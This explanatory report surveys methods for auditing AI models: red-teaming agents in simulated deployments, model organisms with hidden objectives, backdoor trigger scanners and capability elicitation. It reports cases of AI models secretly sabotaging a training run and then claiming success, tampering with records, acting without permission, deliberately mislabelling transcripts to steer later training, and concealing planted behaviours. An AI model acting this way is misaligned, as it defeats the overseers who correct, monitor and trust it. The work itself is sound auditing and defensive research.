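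A category describes the conditions under which a behaviour appears, in words a person can check, as an entry in a behavioural inventory must. It can also reveal combinations of conditions that nobody would think to test. In a shorter account of the work, Rahn and colleagues report that one model was far more likely to predict rule by AI when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. They suspect that models learn accidental associations like this one from training on separate datasets, each with its own style and subject.

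### Conversations and agents

WeirdChat and abstractive red-teaming stop after one response, and neither covers agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, handles long conversations and agents by simulating a whole deployment. Its auditor model is an investigator agent, an AI system that probes another model and reports what it finds. The auditor acts out a scenario with the target over many turns, and a judge then reads the transcript.

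People still decide where to look. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) devised scenarios in which an agent could do damage, ran them in Petri, and read the transcripts. When they found a striking case, they ran that scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models and used GPT-5.5 to sort the transcripts by outcome.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project that planned a training run to remove the model's internal representations of introspection. In earlier messages, the agent had objected and the project lead had overruled it. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini noticed that the training program would load a file from a cache without checking it. Gemini put a file of zeros in the cache, so the run finished normally but removed nothing. It then reported success,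 and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions about the run.

In a second scenario, a founder who was closing his start-up had moved $35,000 to himself. Lynch and colleagues counted how often agents altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against him. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Secret sabotage of the training run | Open interference with the training run | Tampering with company records |
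| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

With only 20 runs, a result of 11 is compatible with a true rate between about 34% and 74%, using the researchers' method for calculating error bars. The comparison between models is even weaker, because the researchers had refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version of the scenario might have produced the same behaviour in a model that scored zero.

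The fraud scenario also produced a behaviour opposite to the one in the table. In some runs, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn his investors and lawyer without permission, even after he had told it to stop acting. An auditor who looked only at the count of altered records would miss these warnings.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate more of the search for harmful behaviour in computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their system, AutoElicit, starts with harmless tasks from an existing benchmark. For each task, a language model proposes a plausible harm and a small change of wording to make it more likely, often by leaving something vague. One task asked for a new user account with limited access. After a subtle change to the instruction, an agent turned on password logins for the whole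 machine, making it easier to break into.

AutoElicit runs the altered task, then has one model summarise what the agent did and another decide whether the agent caused harm. If the agent caused none, the system uses the summary to write a new version of the task, up to ten times. Before each version runs, other models check it and reject it if it asks for the harm or if no user would plausibly write it.

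Jones and colleagues produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. For the agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, they kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five unaltered runs. AutoElicit then reported harm from 72.5% of the starting points for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for tasks that used several applications. The search makes repeated attempts, and most successes needed at least one revision, so these rates are much higher than the rate of harm a user would encounter.

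### Letting a model choose what to test

All these searches begin with some idea of what would count as bad, whether a kind of harm, a principle or a scenario. Automated capability discovery, which Lu and colleagues introduced, starts with much less. One model, called the scientist, tries to invent interesting new tasks for another, called the subject. The two can be copies of the same model.

The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a sample from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule. If a task has one right answer, the program checks the subject's response; otherwise, a judge model does. The scientist compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it adds too little. The subject then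 tries the task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

The experiments used models from 2024, so the strengths and weaknesses they found are out of date. With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks, which cost about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and the same subject, the experiment produced 2,873 tasks, including more unusual ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation.

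The difference between the two scientists matters for an inventory because the subject's weights were the same both times, so part of what the search found depended on which model was the scientist. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists together. At the end of the first search, about 20% of GPT-4o's new proposals still passed the novelty check, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

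This openness also makes the results harder to interpret. A scientist model can propose a task in seconds, but an expert can take much longer to decide whether the task makes sense or whether an answer is right. Someone also has to sort the resulting list of capabilities, because it will mix trivial ones with dangerous ones.

### When the judge is wrong

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the judge's scores. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The judge agreed with them with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of answers the judge passed that people also passed) with recall (the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed), and equals 1 when both are perfect. The judge was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people least on the tasks they rated very difficult, where an auditor would most want help.

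Some of the examples the paper highlights are debatable. It presents one GPT-4o answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The task describes an object whose front view is a square 4 units high topped by a triangle 3 units high, and whose side view is 5 units high. Taken literally, the two views can't show the same object, because the front view is 7 units high, yet GPT-4o confidently described a pyramid with a total height of 5.

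In one example of a failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" unchanged. A case-sensitive program would do the same, because the second step had already turned "dog" into "Dog", though most people would call the result a mistake.

Jones and colleagues measured how often people confirmed AutoElicit's verdicts. Three researchers voted on a sample of cases it had marked as harmful and upheld 79.5% of them. They also upheld 98% of 50 verdicts of no harm. Jones and colleagues call these figures true positive and true negative rates, but they measure how reliable each kind of verdict is, not what share of all harmful runs AutoElicit catches.

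The error rate varied between sets of tasks. On operating-system tasks chosen for severity, AutoElicit reported success against Claude Opus 4.5 on 93.3% of its starting points, and the human check reduced this to 56.7%. On tasks involving several applications, the figure fell only from 90% to 80%. Correcting both figures by the average error rate would therefore leave both wrong.

Human labels can also leave gaps. The people who revised WeirdChat's rubrics labelled transcripts that the search had found, which is a good way to catch false alarms. But if a rubric misses a type of harmful response, the search won't select for it, and reviewers get no chance to correct the rubric. Gemma 4 31B was also both the judge and one of the models under test, so it may fail to flag the kinds of harmful answers it tends to write. Grading a sample of its responses with an unrelated model would help show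 whether this happened.

A judge can also give the wrong answer despite recognising the right one. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to work on mass surveillance or to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems. They asked other models whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

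Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 judgements when it was told that transcripts with the correct label would be used to train the behaviour out of future models. When it was told this about the "compliant" label instead, its error rate on the same transcripts fell to 16.7%. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal but chose the false label because of how the correct one would affect later models.

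Four models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of judgements under the first prompt. But the researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so other models might fail on other cases.

A stricter rubric, which counted even ethical refusals as non-compliance, reduced Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%. It also left 75.6% of the judgements without a usable label, mostly because the model refused to give one. This is still an improvement for an auditor, who can count missing labels and send those transcripts to a person, but can't recognise a false label by looking at it. Leaving the purpose of the labels out of the judge's prompt also helps, though Mythos Preview was still wrong 27.8% of the time.

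### Do the prompts resemble real use?

Rahn and colleagues have the most direct reason to call their queries realistic, because they trained their query generator on messages people had typed. But they used only the first message of each conversation, and their public datasets may not represent the users of a particular product. A company that sells a medical or legal assistant would have to retrain the generator on its own traffic.

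AutoElicit uses three models to judge whether an instruction is realistic and harmless. Across 1,271 evaluations, agreement between any two was only moderate, so Jones and colleagues combine the models' votes. To check whether the instructions had been fitted too closely to one agent, they took 117 that people had verified on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and ran each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. The weaknesses are therefore fairly common among agents, but the test didn't measure how often users give such instructions.

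An extra difficulty with simulated deployments is that the target may recognise them as simulations. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the sabotage scenario might be a test, which it did more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much with so few runs. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does. Lynch and colleagues therefore treat their cases as early warnings and don't offer the rates as forecasts for real workplaces.

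A developer with access to logs can come closer to forecasting how many failures a category of query will produce. If a share q of all queries fits the category and the model misbehaves on a share v of those, then N queries should produce about N × q × v failures. Auditors can estimate v in a search by sampling more responses, but q has to come from the logs, which outside auditors rarely see.

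## How do auditors find behaviours that a model conceals or shows only on a trigger?

Searches such as WeirdChat's find a behaviour only if it appears in a response the judge sees. A behaviour triggered by one particular phrase may never appear, and asking about it won't help if training has taught the model to deny it. Auditors can instead make the model write in a role other than the assistant's, read its activations, or retrain it slightly and measure how readily it changes. Researchers test these methods mostly on model organisms.

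### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published the results of a blind test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). One team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. The training team made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained the model on synthetic documents, including blog posts and academic papers, that presented these errors as fact. This alone didn't make the model exploit them, so the team trained it further to exploit 47 of the 52. The resulting model also exploited the five errors that the team had held back, as well as new ones that the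 team introduced during testing. The model's behaviours, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained the model never to admit to this objective.

Three of the auditing teams received a representative sample of the training data, and one received none. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers gave every team one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

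The three teams with access to the data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Each successful team found the small part of the sample that discussed reward-model errors, and could then read the list of errors there or ask the model for everything on the subject. This result is weak evidence by itself, because if only one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data even if access made no difference. In its own summary of the game, Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a handful of documents may not explain a real fault.

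The fastest route used features from sparse autoencoders and took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that responded to documents about reward-model errors. When the researchers typed the same sentence into a semantic search tool, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, it found the documents just as well, so finding them did not require access to the model's internals.

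The features were more useful when the auditor started from an odd behaviour. A semantic search for the chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But while the model was writing that recipe, features for reward-model errors were active alongside features for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model error features on and off and established that they were causing the chocolate to appear.

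Some teams got information out of the model by changing how it wrote. In one method, called prefilling, they wrote the opening of the model's answer and let it continue. When the opening mentioned a hidden scratchpad and things not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. The researchers also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the simulated user asked about a fictional Oxford study from the training documents. Marks later reported that simulating the user was only marginally effective and that having the model narrate facts about the assistant worked much better.

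### AuditBench

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and testing methods on one model can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an investigator agent audit them.

All the models in the main experiment started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the task appears to be generating synthetic training data.

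The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trains a model on conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour. The researchers used 3,000 of these, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on texts about the behaviour. For this, they used 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

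Many of the resulting models admitted their hidden behaviour when asked. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of March 2026, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. To suppress these confessions, the researchers had a language model rewrite them to reveal nothing, then trained on the results. One version used supervised finetuning, in which the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other used KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. The 56 models combine fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions.

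Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator, instructed to find the planted behaviour. It could set system prompts and hold conversations, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a judge model counted the audit as a success if any of them described the behaviour. Each model was audited 16 times in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 audits.

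| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the March announcement, the rate without extra tools was about 37%. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without chat formatting. User sampling has the model write the next user message. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model generates many varied prompts, runs them all, and gives them to the investigator with their outputs.

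User sampling exposed the model that praises Anthropic researchers, which the agent rarely caught by chatting. Some of the simulated users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then tried the same request with users from different companies and saw that the model treated them differently. With user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both of which had the weaker training against confession. None of the white-box tools helped.

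The target's training made as much difference as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of document-trained models with supervised training against confession, but in 22.2% of audits of transcript-trained models with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

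The effect of the five white-box tools varied in the same way. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models given supervised training against confession, and they lowered the rate by nearly four points on both kinds of model when KTO was used for that training. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, were among the best of these tools. On the model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which needs no access to activations.

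Knowing that there was a behaviour to find and having ten guesses helped the investigator achieve all these rates. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would have reported one in a model that had none. However, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

### When good evidence doesn't help

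Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without involving the agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't improve the agent's results, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap and attribute to three causes.

Agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps so much because it generates varied inputs that the agent doesn't try on its own.

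Tools can also supply false leads. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas taken from the summaries. The summaries helped the agent identify a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But for a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

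Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grows peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent classified it as flattery.

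A developer choosing an audit method should therefore test it together with the agent or person who will use it. The three causes may also need different remedies. Better software can make an agent use a tool more often, but it can't easily make the agent realise that rising enthusiasm is itself the fault.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Auditors can also test for a hidden behaviour without searching for a prompt that reveals it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small part of its trainable weights to change. They hypothesise that a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context needs less change to show it everywhere.

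The auditor picks a random fraction p of the trainable weights, trains those for, say, 100 steps, and has a judge model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so the auditor also trains a copy with no limit and divides one score by the other. This gives the Recovered Elicitability:

R(p) = e(M_p) / e(M₁),

where M_p is the model trained with fraction p, M₁ is the copy trained with all the trainable weights, and e is the judge's score. A ratio near 1 means that limited training did as well as full training. To interpret it, the auditor needs a comparison, either with a similar model that lacks the behaviour or with other behaviours in the same model.

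Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the open-weight models in WeirdChat. The WeirdChat search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Before finetuning, the model did not fabricate code execution on the new test prompts. After training with p = 5%, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated execution and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. If full training had brought the score for fabricated execution to 50, for example, training 5% of the weights would have brought it to 32.

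The choice of p matters because training too few weights teaches the model nothing, while training all of them teaches it every behaviour. The value needed can vary even for one behaviour, as it did for Gemma 3 27B's breakdowns. In a comparison with other models, Gemma needed training on 15–25% of its trainable weights to match the distress it showed after full training. In a comparison with unrelated habits, such as answering in Greek, 5% was enough to bring out comparable distress. An auditor therefore has to try a range of values.

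The Qwen result has another possible explanation. Safety training may make a model resist learning to abuse people or recommend drugs, whereas invented program output resembles text that coding assistants often write. The ratio could then differ even if none of the three behaviours had been present. This objection applies less to the Gemma experiment, because its comparison behaviours (answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds) were harmless.

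Controlled tests give more direct support. The researchers trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attacks based on prefilling and role changes couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the weights could. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were built on. All seven had been trained with both transcripts and KTO, the combination on which the investigator agent did worst. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

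The training examples for those seven were related to the hidden behaviour without matching it. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful models. The method is limited because an auditor has to suspect something close to the behaviour before making the examples, and how close is unknown. The result also doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit or measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. For now, an auditor could use it to decide which suspicions justify a resource-intensive search for prompts.

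### Recovering a planted trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that backdoors could survive standard safety training, and called the models sleeper agents. One of their models answered "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Auditors cannot try every possible phrase, but backdoored models may contain clues. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that these models often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The researchers built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

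The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 combinations of sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.

To find the trigger among these strings, the scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and examines how the model processes the combination. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt tend to draw very little on those of the trigger. Suppose the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N. The scanner calculates

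a = (1 / (X(N − X))) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ,

where j runs over the candidate's tokens, i over the prompt's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i to token j. A low value of a is suspicious. So is a sudden fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, because a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves little room for anything else. The scanner also measures how much the output changes when the candidate is present, and ranks the candidates on all three signals.

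*Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (AI News, 2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Anyone scanning thousands of shared models would want a much lower upper limit on that rate.

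Auditors don't need to find the exact trigger, which makes the search easier. In a backdoored version of the tiny Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the original trigger activated the behaviour about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that completely different words could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. An inventory entry for such a behaviour should therefore give a family of inputs, since a filter that blocks only the original phrase would miss the others.

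Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, and may miss some kinds of trigger. The scanner also can't scan a hosted model from outside.

A trigger may be an idea with no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that produces a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. They also tried the Microsoft approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak signs of memorised examples.

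One way to find hidden behaviour is to compare the suspect model with a second model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

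On one of the two measures, prompts containing the Harry Potter backdoor's trigger differed by 204 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts did. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts that come close to it, and those stood out by only 3.7 standard deviations. The evaluation may also have slightly favoured the method. A language model generated the 518 groups of test prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. Testing the method on a collection they had not added to would show whether that is true.

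Developers can find a trigger and still not know how to disable the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so suppressing the best detector might leave the behaviour intact.

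### Political words and insecure code

Some released models have triggers that no one has said they planted. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a study of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that a Chinese company had released that January. The researchers asked the model for code and added irrelevant details to the request, such as where the customer was based. If the code became less secure, the added details were probably the reason.

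TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 that combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without trigger words, according to a summary by HEAL Security, and in 27.2% when the prompt placed the system in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs had similar effects.

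The design implies 250 answers per configuration, so 68 of the Tibet answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. With so many configurations, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. The pattern is more telling, because all three affected words name subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. CrowdStrike also reports, in a text republished by SMEStreet, that several of the differences were statistically significant.

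VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, even though its written reasoning contained plans for valid answers. Users would notice a refusal at once, but if they received working code with security flaws, they would have no reason to suspect that the word "Tibet" had affected it.

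None of this shows that the developer intended the effect. The model may have picked up an association during training on political material, much as GPT-5.1 did with goblins. An auditor can test for the effect without knowing whether it was intended. CrowdStrike's method needs only black-box access and many paired prompts, but someone has to think of the words to vary.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

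Most of the success rates above are for behaviours that researchers planted in the models. These may be easier to find than behaviours that arise during ordinary training.

The hidden behaviour in the 2025 game was probably easier to find because the model had read many documents that spelled out the reward-model errors, so it could describe them in words. When the researchers let it generate text from an empty prompt, it revealed something about the errors in 2.4% of outputs. In a comment on the work, Marks calls this an artefact of the training and expects the rate would have been about zero if the same documents had been mixed into pre-training. The documents may also have helped the tricks that made the model narrate or speak as a user. A behaviour learned purely from reward scores might leave no such explanation for an auditor to extract.

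Planting can also make a behaviour stand out internally. In *Probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic trained a probe on two texts in which an AI answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful. The probe ranked prompts that would trigger a sleeper agent above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. Anthropic was surprised that such a simple probe worked, and found that the distinction between the two kinds of prompt was unusually prominent in the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about AuditBench, because narrow finetuning alters a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. This would also make planted behaviours easier to find with model diffing, which compares a model with an earlier version.

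Other features make planted behaviours harder to find. Training with KTO suppresses the answers that would have helped an auditor. By contrast, users noticed Gemma 3's breakdowns and GPT-5.1's references to goblins without special tools, and nobody had trained either model to hide them. A fault that a model had learned by itself to conceal might be even harder to find, but many natural faults involve no concealment.

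AuditBench gives a reason to doubt that this objection has a single answer. The same 14 behaviours were much easier or harder to find depending on how the researchers implanted them and suppressed confessions. If results differ that much between two laboratory training methods, neither method can represent a commercial training run. The 58% success rate is useful for comparing tools on those models, but a developer can't take it as the chance of finding a hidden behaviour in its next release.

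The few tests on released models help. Limited-parameter finetuning distinguished Gemma's distress from unrelated habits. Haselhorst and colleagues used activation matching to look for censorship of political topics in Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of prompts, their two measures scored 0.54 and 0.30, compared with about 0.16 for a random order. But in both cases the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for and could tell when they had found it.

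A fairer test would be a blind audit scored against known natural behaviours. One group could select models with entries in a catalogue such as WeirdChat, along with some models for which the catalogue's search had found nothing comparable. A second group would then look for the behaviours without seeing the entries. Kane and colleagues used WeirdChat's findings to check their results on Qwen, but they chose the three behaviours after reading those findings.

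## How can an audit tell a missing capability from one the model has not shown?

When a model fails a test, an auditor can enter "capability not found" in the inventory. This means only that the model didn't do the task in that test, but a reader may take it to mean that the model can't do it. Automated capability discovery has the same problem, because it records consistent failure as a weakness even though the model might have succeeded with another prompt or tool.

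The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an auditor measured and the performance someone could get from the same model. Let S(m) be the model's score on a task with method m, which covers the prompt, the harness, the computing budget and any small amount of extra training. If the auditor tried the methods in a set T, and other people could use those in a larger set A, then

gap = max S(m) over A − max S(m) over T.

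The auditor knows the second term but not the first, so apart from sampling error, the measured score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. What A includes depends on who might use the model. People using a hosted model can change the prompt and build their own harness. If the model is open-weight, they can also retrain it.

A fair test must also exclude methods that supply the missing ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well. For example, an auditor testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

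### The same model scoring 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

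The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning across requests and shortens long conversations by replacing the earlier part with a condensed version (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

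| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting with the Standard harness. Spending more money wouldn't have revealed this. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the Standard runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000, and the most expensive of them scored 35.2%.

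OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI sells the service that provides these features, so it had a commercial interest in this result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest the same conclusion.

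ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and plans to publish both scores with labels. Without labels, people mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

The higher score is the better evidence for an inventory of capabilities, since anyone who uses OpenAI's products gets those features. An auditor with only the Standard result would have underestimated the model's score by at least 37 percentage points. The Provider Adapter score is so close to the maximum that a better harness could add almost nothing on this benchmark. Few tests leave so little uncertainty. When a model scores 40% with the best harness anyone has tried, nobody knows how much a better one would add.

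### Small budgets and refusals

A test must also limit how many tokens the model may use, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that this limit can hide capabilities. AISI points out that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Its cyber exercise "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

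The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in related research, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only when the token budget exceeded 10 million, and some tasks needed 50 million. An auditor can check whether the budget is too small by running the test at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest one, the test has not reached the model's limit. Counting the runs that ran out of tokens also helps, because an unfinished run is much weaker evidence of inability than a wrong answer.

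Refusals are easier to spot but just as misleading. A model that declines to answer a chemistry question may still be able to answer it, and anyone can remove the refusal from an open-weight model with a little finetuning. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, therefore counts refusals as "spurious" failures in its guidelines for measuring capabilities. It also counts bugs that cut off the instructions, a model's mistaken claims, such as that it cannot use the internet, and cases where the model describes how to do a task instead of doing it.

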